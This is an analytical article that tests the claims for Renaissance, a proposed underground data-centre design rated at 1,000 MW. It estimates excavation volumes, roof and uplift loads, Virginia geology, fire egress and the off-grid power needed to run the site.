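# Renaissance: a design for underground data centres

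## What was announced, and what is known of the design

Renaissance is a design for very large underground data centres. A data centre is a building or campus that houses computer servers and the equipment that powers and cools them. The biggest now draw as much electricity as a city. Most data centres buy their electricity from the public grid, and many take cooling water from the local supply, but a Renaissance site is designed to do neither. The Renaissance System, a company founded in 2026, owns the design and launched it in October of that year. *Renaissance unveils subterranean data centre design* (Salivio, 2026) reported the launch on the trade site DataCenterNews on 26 October. Nobody has built a Renaissance site. Web and news searches turn up no company website, press release or later coverage, so Salivio's article is the only readily available public account.

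The company's claims, as reported there, are these:

- The design could support up to 1,000 megawatts (MW) of computing within a 30-acre footprint.
- It would need no grid electricity and no municipal water.
- It would reduce noise and visible structures.
- It would cause no air or water pollution, and would need none of the stormwater ponds that hold contaminants from fossil fuel and industrial activity.
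- It would protect against drone attacks and against electromagnetic pulses (EMP), bursts of fields and currents, for example from a nuclear explosion at high altitude, that can damage electronics. The company puts the EMP protection at "level 3", and at three to ten times military standards.
- It would be less vulnerable to severe weather, supply-chain disruption and attacks on critical infrastructure.
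- It would save more than $100 billion over 30 years, on an estimate for the Virginia market, and more than that further west.

The company has mapped the design for Virginia, West Virginia, Tennessee, New Mexico and Texas, though Salivio names no particular site and does not explain what the mapping involved. No one has verified the environmental claims in the field. The performance figures are design targets that no one has yet measured on a built system.

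Operating without the grid is a choice that any developer willing to pay for a power plant could make. Fitting 1,000 MW into 30 acres would be an engineering achievement. The saving is a forecast, and its size depends on what the company compares its design with.

### The reference site

The 1,000 MW is IT load, the power that the computing equipment alone draws. It excludes fans, pumps, chillers and electrical losses. Engineers express that overhead as power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is the site's total power divided by its IT load. At a PUE of 1.2, each watt of computing requires another 0.2 watts of overhead.

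Salivio reports no PUE for Renaissance, so any calculation has to assume one. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates the size of AI data centres from satellite images, permits and company disclosures. The default values in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) are about 1.2 at peak for hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon) and 1.4 for everyone else. A reference site for testing the company's claims can therefore have 1,000 MW of IT load, an assumed PUE of 1.2, and 30 acres, or about 121,400 square metres. Its total demand is

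1,000 MW × 1.2 = 1,200 MW.

If the reference site ran at that level all year, it would use about 10.5 terawatt-hours. That is one and a half times as much electricity as San Diego uses, which averages some 800 MW according to Epoch AI. The assumption of 1.2 is generous for a young company with no built example. At 1.4 the total would be 1,400 MW, which would require space for another 200 MW of generation.

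The claimed saving is in total cost of ownership, which means all the costs of building, equipping, powering and running a facility over a stated period, here 30 years. Salivio gives no breakdown, so the saving could come from any of these costs.

At 1,000 MW, a full-size Renaissance site would rank with the largest AI data centres now running. Epoch AI estimates the IT load of Colossus 2, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, that belongs to Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, at 946 MW. Colossus 2 was the largest operating AI data centre until a week before the Renaissance launch, when the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle, Indiana, overtook it by growing from 910 to 1,037 MW on 19 October, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* (2026). The order of the two is not certain, since Epoch AI expects only about 80% of its estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. Epoch AI also tracks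 five sites that would be larger than a Renaissance site, as their owners plan to go beyond 1,500 MW by 2028.

According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026), the data centre's owner installed natural gas turbines just across the state line in Mississippi to power it quickly, and cools it with air-cooled condensers and chillers. The estimated capital cost is $35.8 billion. Private generation and air cooling therefore already exist at close to 1,000 MW, but above ground and with gas. No one has yet shown the same computing power below ground, on a small plot and without the emissions.

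The plot is small. Brasfield & Gorrie's *Project Blackwell* describes a conventional single-storey data centre that the contractor built in Atlanta. That project has no connection to Channing Blackwell, the engineer behind Renaissance, and Renaissance Tech Park in Fairfax, Virginia, is also a separate venture. Two planned Texas sites are closer in size to the reference site. StorageNewsletter's *Crusoe and Lancium Announce 1.0 Gigawatt AI Data Center Campus in Childress* (2026) describes one, a grid-connected campus. Data Center Frontier's *ECL Debuts 1 GW Off-Grid Hydrogen-Powered 'AI Factory' Data Center* describes the other, an off-grid site near Houston. ECL's 2024 pitch resembled Renaissance's, with zero emissions and zero water use.

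| Site | Power (MW) | Land (acres) | MW per acre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renaissance (design target) | 1,000 | 30 | 33 |
| Project Blackwell, Atlanta | 100 | 28 | 3.6 |
| Crusoe and Lancium, Childress | 1,000 | 270 | 3.7 |
| ECL, near Houston | 1,000 | over 600 | under 1.7 |

Renaissance would use its land about nine times as intensively as the Atlanta and Childress sites. Some of that gap may come from how the land was measured. The Childress figure covers a whole campus, whereas Renaissance's 30-acre "footprint" could mean the plot, the buried structure or only the part visible at the surface, and it may not include the power plant and cooling equipment.

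Stacking the equipment on several levels could close some of the remaining gap. The Atlanta building has 450,000 square feet of floor, a little over 10 acres, for its 100 MW. At the same density, ten times the power would need 103 acres of floor, which would fit on a 30-acre plot in four full levels, or in fewer if the equipment stood closer together. Four levels is not unusual for a building, but putting them underground would require a very large excavation.

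### The case against the alternatives

The Renaissance System makes the case for its design largely by criticising other designs, mainly the conventional above-ground data centre. It calls this a "megabox" and argues that it becomes more costly and harder to permit as sites grow.

A recent case in Virginia offers some support for the design on permits. *Blackstone-owned QTS abandons planned world's largest data center campus* (Uko, 2026) reported in July that the developer QTS, owned by the investment firm Blackstone, had given up a planned 2,100-acre campus called the Digital Gateway after years of lawsuits. This is good evidence that very large campuses attract determined opponents. It is weaker evidence that building underground would help, because the project finally failed over a procedural fault with a newspaper notice, which burying the buildings would not have fixed.

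The claim about cost is harder to check. Epoch AI's estimates for Colossus 2 work out to about $38 million per megawatt both at 239 MW and at 946 MW, and its estimate for New Carlisle gives the same figure. These estimates look like a fixed rate multiplied by power, so they cannot show whether a bigger site costs more per megawatt.

The company also criticises fuel cells, which turn fuel into electricity by a chemical reaction instead of burning it. Developers have begun to order them on a very large scale. Oracle (2026) announced in April that up to 2,450 MW of fuel cells from Bloom Energy would fully power Project Jupiter, a campus in New Mexico, replacing the gas turbines and diesel generators in the earlier plan. The Renaissance System objects that fuel cells still leave a community with gas infrastructure for the long term. The objection is fair where the cells run on natural gas, as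 Bloom's usually do.

The company promises no air pollution and complains about long-term gas infrastructure. Taken at face value, these statements seem to rule out gas turbines, gas engines and gas-fed fuel cells as the source of Renaissance's own 1,200 MW. Salivio does not report what the source would be instead.

The company discusses computing in space more briefly. It argues that limits on maintenance force an operator to supply more IT equipment than the work needs, since a failed part in orbit usually goes unrepaired. This seems right, but it is not a reason to build underground rather than on the surface, where technicians have the easiest access.

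The power source is the most important detail missing from the public account. Salivio does not give the depth or number of levels, or say whether builders would work in an open pit and then bury the structure, a method called cut-and-cover, or mine a cavern. The public account also omits how heat would leave the site, where any water would come from, and which military standard the EMP comparison uses. No investor, customer or construction partner is named. Salivio mentions no patent, although the whole business consists of licensing intellectual property.

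A company that sells a design has an obvious reason to withhold the details, but naming a fuel reveals little. ECL, for example, announced at the start that its site would run on hydrogen and that the cloud company Lambda would be the first tenant.

### The engineer and the licence

Channing Blackwell, P.E. (a state-licensed professional engineer), is the only person who speaks for the project in Salivio's article. The article doesn't state his position in the company, but he describes the design as his and his team's work over the past twelve months. By his account, he started at the age of twelve, in the 1970s, on heavy construction sites in and around Washington with his father, William Blackwell, also a P.E. The "50-plus years" of engineering experience he cites must therefore reach back to his teens or earlier. Those jobs included Metro tunnels and deep shoring, the bracing that holds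 up the sides of an excavation, which is relevant experience for building underground in Virginia. He does not mention data centres or power plants, which the project also involves, though members of his team may know them well.

An engineer of the same name owns Blackwell Grp LLC, a firm in Gainesville, Virginia. A company announcement in Informed Infrastructure, *Blackwell Grp LLC’s CEO Cites Hem Rana’s Professional Engineering License*, lists the National World War II Memorial among the firm's past projects. Fauquier County (2025) lists Channing Blackwell, P.E., of Blackwell Group LLC as an approved third-party inspector for soils and concrete, among other things. This is probably the same man, but neither document mentions Renaissance, and Salivio does not mention the firm.

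His stated motives are local. He speaks of living in the shadow of "dystopian, prison-like buildings", and of his mother, Patricia Keel Blackwell, who he says played a leading part in the campaign to keep Disney out of Haymarket, Virginia. That fight began in November 1993, when Disney announced a history theme park 3.5 miles from the Manassas Civil War battlefield, at the centre of a development that would have grown to about 3,000 acres. According to the National Park Service's *Battling for Manassas*, the state and the county wanted the jobs and tax revenue, while many residents of the surrounding countryside feared traffic and sprawl, and prominent historians sided with them. Disney dropped the plan in 1994.

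Haymarket is in Prince William County, where QTS wanted to build the Digital Gateway, and the argument over data centres there is much the same. Blackwell offers Renaissance as a way to have the revenue without the eyesore, a "purple design" that both Republican and Democratic states could accept.

The company plans to license the design and provide "professional engineering oversight", while partners for each site would carry out the site-specific design and construction. Deployment would be modular, but the size of a module is not public. The 1,000 MW figure is a maximum, so the first site could be much smaller. The company also plans a rating system that communities and regulators could use to judge deployments.

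A licence to a building design normally gives a developer the right to use the design, along with standard drawings and specifications. It cannot include finished construction documents, because ground conditions vary between sites. The licensee must still find land and money, have the soil and rock investigated, obtain permits and buy the computers. The project also needs an engineer of record, the licensed professional engineer who seals the drawings and is responsible for them.

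Under the Virginia Administrative Code's *Use of seal*, an engineer who seals a document indicates direct control and personal supervision of the work and accepts responsibility for it. Engineers may use another professional's design, but another rule in the code requires them to review it as thoroughly as if they had supervised it themselves. They also take full responsibility for any unsealed work they use and for any change they make to sealed work. Guidance from the West Virginia Board of Architects says that a licensee may not seal another designer's standard plans. An architect or engineer who has a West Virginia licence and is in responsible charge of preparing the documents must seal them.

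This means that a company with a standard design and five states under consideration must have someone recheck the design in detail for each site. Blackwell or a colleague might do this in Virginia; the phrase about oversight does not rule that out. An outside engineer would need the depth, loads and calculations, which the company has not yet disclosed.

The company hopes to sign its first commercial agreements in Virginia in the first quarter of 2027, subject to permits and negotiations with investors. Salivio reports no date for breaking ground or starting operations. For comparison, crews at Colossus 2, a surface project, began clearing land beside an existing building at the end of February 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the site had reached 946 MW by the middle of June 2026, less than sixteen months later.

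## Digging the space and holding it up

Renaissance does not specify how to make room for its data centre, and the method affects where the data centre could go and how much it would cost. A developer can take over an existing mine or bunker, excavate a new cavern in rock, or build in a newly dug pit and cover the building with soil.

### Three ways to make the space

An old mine is the cheapest place to start because the excavation is already paid for. The most suitable ones are dry mines in limestone or other hard rock, where miners cut wide rooms and left thick pillars to hold up the roof. Engineers first survey the roof and pillars. Crews then pull down loose rock, pin the roof with long steel bolts, spray weak patches with concrete and install drains and pumps. The computers usually go into separate buildings inside the mine to protect them from drips and flakes of rock. Area Development's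 *Not Data Mining, But a Mine for Data* (2010) describes concrete buildings of this kind that SpringNet, a utility-owned operator in Springfield, Missouri, put up in an old limestone mine. The site also has its own underground substation, generators and batteries.

A developer who takes over a mine also takes on its defects. Pillars shed rock over the decades, and if one fails, its load passes to the pillars around it, which may fail in turn and let the ground above sink. A mine below the water table (the level beneath which water fills every pore and crack in the ground) starts to flood when the pumps stop. The developer also has to work with the existing shape of the space. The irregular layout of a 1950s radar bunker at Ash in Kent, which now houses a data centre, leaves much more empty space than a rectangular building would, according to BeBeez's *Inside the data center built to withstand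 a nuclear blast* (2025).

Mining a new cavern gives the owner control over its shape and depth, but it needs strong rock with few fractures. Crews drive a sloping tunnel or sink a shaft, then excavate the top of the cavern. They drill holes in the rock face, fill them with explosive, detonate it, clear the fumes with fans and haul away the rubble. Each blast advances the face by a few metres. They bolt the fresh roof and spray it with concrete before continuing. Once the whole roof is secure, they dig down to the floor in steps.

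Good rock mostly holds itself up, because the weight above arches over the opening and presses down on either side. The ice-hockey hall that Norway blasted out of gneiss at Gjøvik for the 1994 Winter Olympics spans about 60 metres, though most caverns are far narrower. The most common failure is a block sliding out where fractures cross. Crews can also hit a fault, a band of crushed rock that may release a rush of water. Even a stable cavern can drain the groundwater above it, which dries up wells and makes clay soils settle under buildings.

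Caverns also need rock between them. If caverns 20 metres wide alternated with pillars 20 metres wide, half the ground would stay in place, and the 30-acre reference site would have only 15 acres of floor per storey. The owner could buy the rights to extend the caverns beneath neighbouring land, but then "30 acres" would describe only the surface site.

Cut-and-cover suits nearly any ground that machines can dig or explosives can break. Builders start with the walls, which may be concrete cast in a deep trench or steel posts with boards between them. They lower the water table with wells where necessary, then dig in stages, bracing the walls at each stage with steel struts or with anchors drilled into the soil behind. Channing Blackwell says he trained in this kind of work, called deep shoring. At the bottom, builders cast a base slab, put up the structure, wrap it in a waterproof membrane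 and put soil back over the roof.

The pit is most dangerous while it is open. If the walls bend inwards, the ground behind them sinks, along with any road, pipe or house on it. Soft clay can squeeze up through the floor. In sand, water rising from below can loosen the floor until it behaves like a liquid and no longer supports the base of the walls. After completion, the main problems are leaks and uplift, the tendency of a hollow box to float in wet ground.

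Cut-and-cover seems the most likely method for Renaissance. The design is meant to be standard across five states, and there may not be a suitable mine under every site. Its compact footprint also suits a box better than a field of caverns and pillars. I am inferring this from a public description with little detail, and the company may plan to use another method.

### The ground in Northern Virginia

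In Virginia, the company's first target, the ground varies a lot over short distances. Near the Potomac, in Alexandria and along the eastern edge of Fairfax County, it is made up of the sands, gravels and clays of the Coastal Plain, which are easy to dig but hard to support. The sands let water through freely, and some of the clays swell when wet and have caused landslides. A deep pit here would need watertight walls.

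Most of Fairfax County lies on the Piedmont, a belt of old metamorphic rock such as schist and gneiss. Weathering has turned its top into saprolite, which still looks like rock but can be dug like soil. The saprolite may be a few metres thick or several tens of metres, so a large pit could have soft walls at one end and need blasting at the other. Some of the county's rock also contains natural asbestos, so crews digging there have to control the dust.

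The main data centre districts are further west. Ashburn, Manassas, Gainesville and Haymarket all lie in the Culpeper Basin, a trough that filled with mud and sand about 200 million years ago. The fill has hardened into siltstone, sandstone and shale, which often lie within a few metres of the surface. Excavators can tear up the weathered top, but crews need hydraulic hammers or explosives below that. Sheets of diabase, a dark and very hard igneous rock, also cut through the basin. A pit in diabase would have strong walls but would be slow to dig.

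The water table in the Piedmont and the basin commonly lies within 15 metres of the surface, and it is higher in valleys and after wet winters, so a 15-metre pit would go below it at most sites. The water moves mainly through fractures, which makes the flow into a pit hard to predict. One borehole can be almost dry while another nearby hits a fracture that could supply a well.

In the Shenandoah Valley, west of the Blue Ridge, the problem is karst, a landscape of sinkholes, caves and underground streams that forms as rainwater slowly dissolves limestone and dolomite. A hidden void beneath the base slab could let part of the building sink and crack, and a channel full of water could overwhelm the pumps. A smaller area of karst lies north of Leesburg, in Loudoun County, so a developer cannot rule it out just by staying east of the mountains.

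Most of America's underground data centres are also in limestone, but they occupy large, dry mines, while Northern Virginia's old mines are mostly small metal workings. Conditions differ again in the other states on the company's list. In south-eastern New Mexico, for instance, a deep cavern might be in salt, which is dry but creeps under pressure and gradually closes any opening. Engineers would need to drill boreholes at a particular site before they could choose a method or a wall thickness.

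### A pit fifteen metres deep

Suppose that builders excavate the whole of the reference site to a depth of 15 metres, with vertical walls. The volume is

121,400 m² × 15 m ≈ 1.8 million m³.

Broken ground takes up more room than solid ground because gaps open between the pieces. If it swells by 40%, a reasonable figure where much of the ground is rock, the volume to haul rises to about 2.5 million cubic metres, or roughly 210,000 truckloads of 12 cubic metres each. Softer ground that swells by 25% would take about 190,000 loads.

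If the digging took two years of 250 working days each, about 425 full trucks would leave each working day. Over ten hours, a full truck would leave every 85 seconds, and as many empty ones would come back. Neighbours would have to put up with this traffic before getting the lower noise and fewer visible structures that the company offers communities.

The builder could haul away less soil by keeping what will go back on the roof. A 3-metre layer would use a fifth of the excavated soil, but the pit fills the plot, so this soil would have to be stored elsewhere in the meantime. Sloping the sides of the pit would save on walls, but at 45 degrees it would shrink the floor from 30 acres to about 25. A 30-acre structure therefore needs a construction site of well over 30 acres, at least for a few years.

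Fadilpasic (2026), in *There's A Big Problem With Building Data Centers Underground*, set out the common objections to burying data centres three weeks before the Renaissance launch. One is the expense of a shell strong enough to bear the soil above it. Soil weighs around 19 kilonewtons per cubic metre, so 3 metres of it press on the roof with

3 m × 19 kN/m³ = 57 kilopascals (kPa),

or nearly 6 tonnes on each square metre. For an ordinary flat roof, American designers commonly allow about 1 kPa for people and equipment, and rather more where it snows heavily. The buried roof has to carry more than fifty times that.

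Engineers regularly deal with such loads, for example in metro stations and covered reservoirs. A concrete roof a metre thick adds about 24 kPa of its own weight, for a total of 81 kPa. If the columns stand 9 metres apart in both directions, each supports 81 square metres of roof, a load of about 670 tonnes. A reinforced concrete column about a metre across can carry that. The reference site would need around 1,500 of these columns on each level.

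Wider gaps between columns quickly become expensive. For a simple beam of span *L* under an even load *w*, the greatest bending moment is *wL*²/8, so doubling the span quadruples the bending. Open floors make equipment easier to arrange, but they require a much heavier roof. Reducing the soil cover to one metre would lower its pressure on the roof to only 19 kPa and still support grass, though it would give less protection. Fadilpasic's point about expense therefore holds, but the structure can be made strong enough.

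Waterproofing, another of Fadilpasic's objections, is more troublesome because it has to last for decades. Concrete cracks and membranes tear, and leaks are hard to trace because water can travel a long way behind a wall before it drips. The best approach is to plan for leaks by building a second wall inside the first, with a drained gap between them, and collecting the water in sumps with pumps on backup power. This works as long as somebody maintains the drains and pumps for the life of the building.

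Keeping water out also creates the problem of uplift. Suppose that the water table is 3 metres down, level with the top of the buried roof. The underside of the base is then 12 metres below it, and the water pushes up with

12 m × 9.81 kN/m³ ≈ 118 kPa.

Across the whole site, the uplift from groundwater comes to nearly 1.5 million tonnes of force. The soil on the roof pushes down with 57 kPa. If the roof, base and intermediate floor contain 3 metres of concrete between them, they add 72 kPa. The total of 129 kPa keeps the box in the ground with a margin of less than 10%, about the smallest a designer would accept. If the water rose to the surface in a very wet season, the uplift would reach 147 kPa, and the box would start to lift unless piles or anchors held it down.

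The risk of groundwater lifting the structure is highest just before the soil goes back. The concrete alone provides 72 kPa of downward pressure against 118 kPa of uplift, so the pumps that lower the water table must keep running until enough soil covers the roof. Anchors and thicker slabs are common ways to resist uplift, but at this scale they use a lot of steel and concrete.

### Fitting 1,000 megawatts into 30 acres

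At 33 MW per acre, Renaissance would be about nine times as dense as Project Blackwell in Atlanta. The computers themselves are the easy part. They stand in racks, steel cabinets about the size of a large refrigerator, and a dense rack for AI work can draw about 142 kW. At that rate 1,000 MW would need

1,000,000 kW ÷ 142 kW ≈ 7,000 racks.

If each rack takes 3 square metres, including its share of the aisles, the racks would together need about 21,000 square metres, roughly a sixth of one 30-acre level.

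This is only possible because AI equipment uses so much power per rack. BeBeez reports that racks at Ash average around 5 kW. At that density, 1,000 MW would require 200,000 racks, which would fill almost five levels. Densities are still rising. Lefdal Mine Datacenter, in a former olivine mine on Norway's west coast, can already support liquid-cooled racks of 300 kW and is designing for 400 kW, according to BeBeez's *Data mining* (2025).

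Most of a data centre's floor area is used for things other than racks. According to Brasfield & Gorrie, 181,744 of the Atlanta building's 450,000 square feet are white space, the floor area for computing equipment. The other 60% holds everything else, such as transformers, switchgear, batteries, cooling plant and corridors. This share can be far higher. Udinmwen (2026), in *Developer bets $183 million on a downtown 20-story data center*, covers a tower proposed for Kansas City in which power and cooling would take up 18 of the 20 floors. That is an extreme case, but it shows why the number of racks isn't enough to work out how much space a data centre needs.

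The depth of the pit limits the number of levels. Soil takes up 3 of the 15 metres and concrete another 3, which leaves 9 metres of clear height, enough for two rather low storeys. Two levels would provide 60 acres of floor, so each acre would have to support 16.7 MW, compared with 9.7 MW in the Atlanta building. Denser racks could probably close that gap, though pipes, cables and smoke ducts would also have to fit under the 4.5-metre ceiling. Four levels would match the Atlanta density, but the pit would have to be about 25 metres deep, which would mean digging out 3 million cubic metres, or some 350,000 truckloads.

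The standard halls at Lefdal, an existing underground site, are 12 metres high, have up to 800 square metres of white space per floor, and provide 10 to 15 MW each. A Renaissance site of 1,000 MW would need 67 to 100 such halls. At full size, they would cover 44% to 66% of the 30 acres, not counting the streets between them or their shared power and cooling plant. Fitting them in would be tight but possible, and the pit would need to be about 3 metres deeper than the one assumed here.

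The computing and the electrical equipment that directly serves it could probably fit in 30 acres. A 1,200 MW power plant and the coolers, which need open air, are much less likely to fit there too, but the company's 30-acre footprint may not include them.

### What others have built

Companies have been putting computers underground since the mid-1990s, mostly in spaces that already existed. BeBeez's *From the mushroom cloud to cloud computing* (2025) follows the trend from Cold War bunkers, such as two beneath the Swiss Alps that Mount10 converted in 1996, to abandoned mines and caves. TechTarget's *Benefits and challenges of underground data centers* includes among its American examples a Houston fallout shelter with concrete walls 3 feet thick, built for 300 people. Unused parts of mines are more common, and Data Center Post notes that some of those mines are still active.

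One of the best-known conversions is Pionen, a 1943 civil defence bunker about 100 feet below Stockholm where the internet provider Bahnhof keeps servers. *Inside the World of Underground Data Bunkers* (Miller, 2026) describes both Pionen and the site at Boyers, Pennsylvania, where the storage company Iron Mountain occupies a limestone mine that operated from 1902 into the early 1950s. The Boyers data centre is 220 feet down, according to Fierce Network's *Data centers are ugly why not bury them all*, and Bisnow puts its capacity at 40 MW.

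Lefdal appears to be the largest underground data centre with a published electrical capacity. In March 2026, 3i Infrastructure, an investment company that was buying a majority stake, reported 37 MW in operation and 43 MW under construction. BeBeez's feature on the mine reports 80 MW already in use, but that is the sum of the two figures, so it probably includes capacity that customers had ordered but could not yet use. The 37 MW figure is safer, and a full-size Renaissance site would have 27 times that capacity.

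| Site | Depth | Power | Origin of the space |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pionen, Stockholm | about 30 m | no figure | Bunker, 1943 |
| Ash, Kent | no figure | 3 MW | Radar bunker, 1950s |
| Boyers, Pennsylvania | 67 m | 40 MW | Limestone mine, opened 1902 |
| Lefdal, Norway | 60 m below sea level | 37 MW, plus 43 MW under construction | Olivine mine; data centre since 2017 |
| Oracle, Jerusalem | about 50 m | no figure | New construction, opened 2021 |
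| VisionWave, Israel (proposal) | no figure | 10.5 MW in first phase | New excavation |
| Renaissance (design target) | not disclosed | 1,000 MW | Not disclosed |

According to BeBeez, the Lefdal mine has up to 120,000 square metres of floor (almost exactly 30 acres) in 75 halls, and most of its caverns are still empty. The operator plans 80 MW in a first phase and 120 MW in a second, and hopes to add 200 MW in a third. Even with all three phases, the mine would have only 400 MW.

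3i Infrastructure's *Lefdal Mine Datacenter* advertises "structurally lower capex" (capital spending) for a data centre in a former mine, but that saving depends on the space having already been dug. Fadilpasic also makes an exception for old mines, because they avoid most of the extra cost of building underground. Neither argument applies to a developer who must first dig out 1.8 million cubic metres.

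Miller writes that most underground projects use existing caves, mines and shelters, and there seems to be no reliable count of newly dug sites. An early example of a newly dug site is the Cheyenne Mountain Complex in Colorado, which the American government built inside a granite mountain to keep its command computers working through a nuclear war, and which has operated since 1967. Oracle's cloud data centre in Jerusalem opened in 2021, about 50 metres below a technology park. In China, Tencent dug tunnels into a hill in Guizhou province for a data centre that began operating in 2018. These projects show that a government or a large company can dig new space for a data centre when it has a strong enough reason, but none of them has a published IT load anywhere near 1,000 MW.

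In June 2026 VisionWave, an American company listed on Nasdaq, signed preliminary terms for a hardened underground data centre in Israel. The first phase would have 10 halls, 15,000 square metres of space and 10.5 MW of IT load. That is about 2.8 MW per acre of floor, a sixth of the density Renaissance would need on two levels, partly because the plan duplicates all the power and cooling equipment.

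The plan may still be at an early stage. Market News Updates' *Data Center Market Surges* (2026), a promotional release for which VisionWave paid $4,900, places the campus both in Beth Shemesh, near Jerusalem, and next to the Galilee Medical Center, more than 100 kilometres to the north. The terms do not bind the parties to build anything, and VisionWave has not yet raised the money.

Ash may be the most similar site to a cut-and-cover Renaissance site, since it is a purpose-built concrete structure in a bed of sand, with a reinforced slab on top. Its capacity is 3 MW, and its power and cooling plant is on the surface.

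### Air, fire and escape

Fadilpasic regards air quality as the biggest difficulty, because an underground data centre needs costly ventilation and humidity control. Moisture seeps through walls, and new concrete gives off water for months after builders pour it. Radon, a radioactive gas that rises from rock and soil, can also build up in closed spaces.

This objection looks weaker than the one about water. Liquid carries away most of the heat from the densest AI racks, so the fans have less air to move than in an older data centre, and few people work inside. Dehumidifiers and steady ventilation can deal with the rest. Fadilpasic reports that humidity in some mines is close to perfect, and Miller says Boyers stays at 53 to 55°F (about 12 to 13°C) with controlled humidity. A damp new box in Virginia would take more effort to keep dry than a mine that is already dry, but it could be done with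 ordinary equipment.

Air matters much more in a fire, because smoke rises and people leaving an underground building have to climb in the same direction. Firefighters must go down through the heat to reach the flames, and there are no windows to break to let the smoke out. Engineers therefore divide the building into compartments with fire-resistant walls, draw smoke out through separate shafts and blow clean air into the stairwells to keep them clear. Sprinklers or fine water mist can control most fires. Some operators prefer to flood a room with gas, which avoids damaging the electronics, but some gases work by lowering the oxygen level and can endanger anyone still inside.

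Batteries and fuel need the most care. Data centres rely on batteries for the seconds or minutes before backup generators start, and many now use lithium-ion cells. A damaged cell can overheat and set off the cells around it, giving off toxic and flammable gas that may explode in a confined space. These fires can also reignite hours after they seem to be out. The simplest precaution is to keep batteries and fuel on the surface or in small separate vaults, each with its own exhaust. Ash's diesel generators are above ground. However, anything moved to the surface takes up land and makes the site harder to conceal.

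The size of the reference site makes escape harder. A square of 30 acres is about 348 metres on each side, so its centre is 174 metres from the nearest edge. American codes typically allow people in an office building with sprinklers to walk about 90 metres to an exit, so stairs around the edge would not be enough. A four-by-four grid of 16 stairwells would keep the longest walk to about 87 metres, measured along right-angled paths. The stairwells, smoke shafts, air intakes and freight entrances would all have to reach the surface, so a Renaissance site would have a fair number of small buildings on its lawn.

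A single guarded entrance, however, makes it easier to keep intruders out. Capacity Media's *Data Centre of the Month* presents Lefdal's single way in and out as an attraction, and Miller notes that Boyers has only one entrance road. But this arrangement could endanger staff who need to get out, unless there are also emergency exits or refuges where they can wait safely. Lefdal may well have these, since a description written for customers would have little reason to mention them.

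### Replacing and adding equipment

A data centre's computers wear out or become obsolete well before the building does. BeBeez's feature on Lefdal gives most supercomputers a life of five to seven years. If that held for Renaissance's 7,000 racks, staff would have to replace between 1,000 and 1,400 of them a year, or four to six every working day. Over the 30 years of the company's savings estimate, the site would go through at least four generations of computers, and staff would have to take each generation underground and later bring it back up.

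The loads are also getting bigger. Mats Andersson, Lefdal's chief commercial officer, expects that within three or four years some equipment will arrive fully assembled on skids measuring 3 metres by 6 and weigh about 35,000 pounds, or 16 tonnes. Lefdal is preparing wider doors and stronger floors for it. Spread evenly over the skid, that weight exerts a pressure of less than 9 kPa, which is small compared with the load from soil on a buried roof, but wheels concentrate it on a few points. The lifts, corridors and corners have to suit the largest piece anyone will want to move, because they are hard to widen later.

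A ramp would avoid dependence on lifts. At a slope of one in ten, a 15-metre pit needs 150 metres of ramp and a 25-metre pit needs 250 metres, which is most of the length of the site. Large transformers are a worse problem because they can weigh well over 100 tonnes. Datacenter Forum (2023) reported that Lefdal put its transformers in separate halls deep inside the mountain, but an old mine already has tunnels wide enough for heavy vehicles. A buried box needs either a ramp that can carry the same loads or a hatch in the roof with room for a crane beside it.

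Fadilpasic's remaining objection is that underground sites are hard to enlarge, because each addition means more drilling or blasting. Lefdal avoids this problem because it uses only one of its six mine levels for computing, according to 3i Infrastructure, and a new customer there typically moves in about 12 months after signing a contract. At a newly dug site, Renaissance's modular deployment might partly solve the problem. If each module were a separate box, crews could dig the next one while the first was running. They would have to limit the vibration from blasting and build a strong wall between the two, since digging beside a buried structure removes the soil pressing on one side of it.

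The alternative is to dig the whole pit first and add equipment as customers arrive. This avoids disturbing running computers, but the owner pays for all the excavation and most of the concrete before the site earns anything, betting that tenants will eventually want the full 1,000 MW.

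## Making 1,200 megawatts without the grid

The reference site needs 1,200 MW day and night, the output of a large power station. That comes to 28,800 megawatt-hours a day and 10.5 terawatt-hours a year. The Renaissance System has not disclosed what would produce this power, so the only way to test the claim is to work out what each possible source would require.

### What has to replace a grid connection

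A grid connection supplies backup as well as energy. Hundreds of power stations feed the grid, so a customer rarely notices when one fails. An off-grid site needs its own spare generators, and the number depends on the size of each generator.

If the site ran on 2.5 MW gas engines, it would need 480 of them running at all times. Ross reports in *Point Pleasant data center* that the developer Nscale plans to install engines of this size at its Monarch campus in West Virginia. If each engine is out of service 5% of the time, and the engines fail independently, a fleet of 530, only about 10% more than the minimum, would fall short less than 0.001% of the time. That meets the 99.999% reliability that developers normally count on, according to *The Great Power Secession* (Hester, 2026).

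Large machines need proportionally more backup. Three 400 MW turbine blocks could carry the site's load, but one might fail while another was down for maintenance, so the owner would need five, or 2,000 MW of plant for 1,200 MW of demand. Small engines therefore suit an off-grid site, even though they burn more fuel.

A site with a single gas pipeline would need a fuel reserve, because spare engines don't help if the gas stops. A day's gas for an efficient 1,200 MW plant would take up about 8,500 cubic metres when chilled to a liquid. Diesel generators could take over instead, but they would use some 15 million litres in two days. Either reserve would probably have to stay on the surface because of the fire risk.

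The grid also keeps the frequency steady. American equipment runs on alternating current at 60 cycles a second, or 60 hertz, and that frequency follows the speed of the spinning generators. When demand exceeds the power going into them, they slow down. The frequency falls at a rate of

*f*₀ × Δ*P* ÷ (2*HS*),

where *f*₀ is the normal frequency, Δ*P* is the shortfall, *S* is the capacity of the running machines, and *H* is the number of seconds for which the energy stored in their rotation could supply full output. With *H* at 2 seconds, a sudden shortfall of 120 MW at the reference site gives

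60 × 120 ÷ (2 × 2 × 1,200) = 1.5 hertz per second.

In about two seconds the frequency would be low enough for generators to start disconnecting to avoid damage, which would make the shortfall worse. On the grid that serves the eastern United States, with hundreds of thousands of megawatts running, the same shortfall would barely change the frequency.

When a company trains a large AI model, thousands of chips repeatedly calculate in step and then pause together to exchange results, so the site's power demand can rise or fall sharply in less than a second. The Caterpillar engines on order for Monarch can go from zero to full load in about seven seconds, according to Cleanview's *Monarch Compute Campus*. That is fast for an engine, but too slow to keep up with these changes in demand.

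Batteries can fill the gap. If demand jumped by 300 MW and the engines caught up at a steady rate over seven seconds, the batteries would have to supply

½ × 300 MW × 7 s = 1,050 megajoules, or about 0.3 megawatt-hours.

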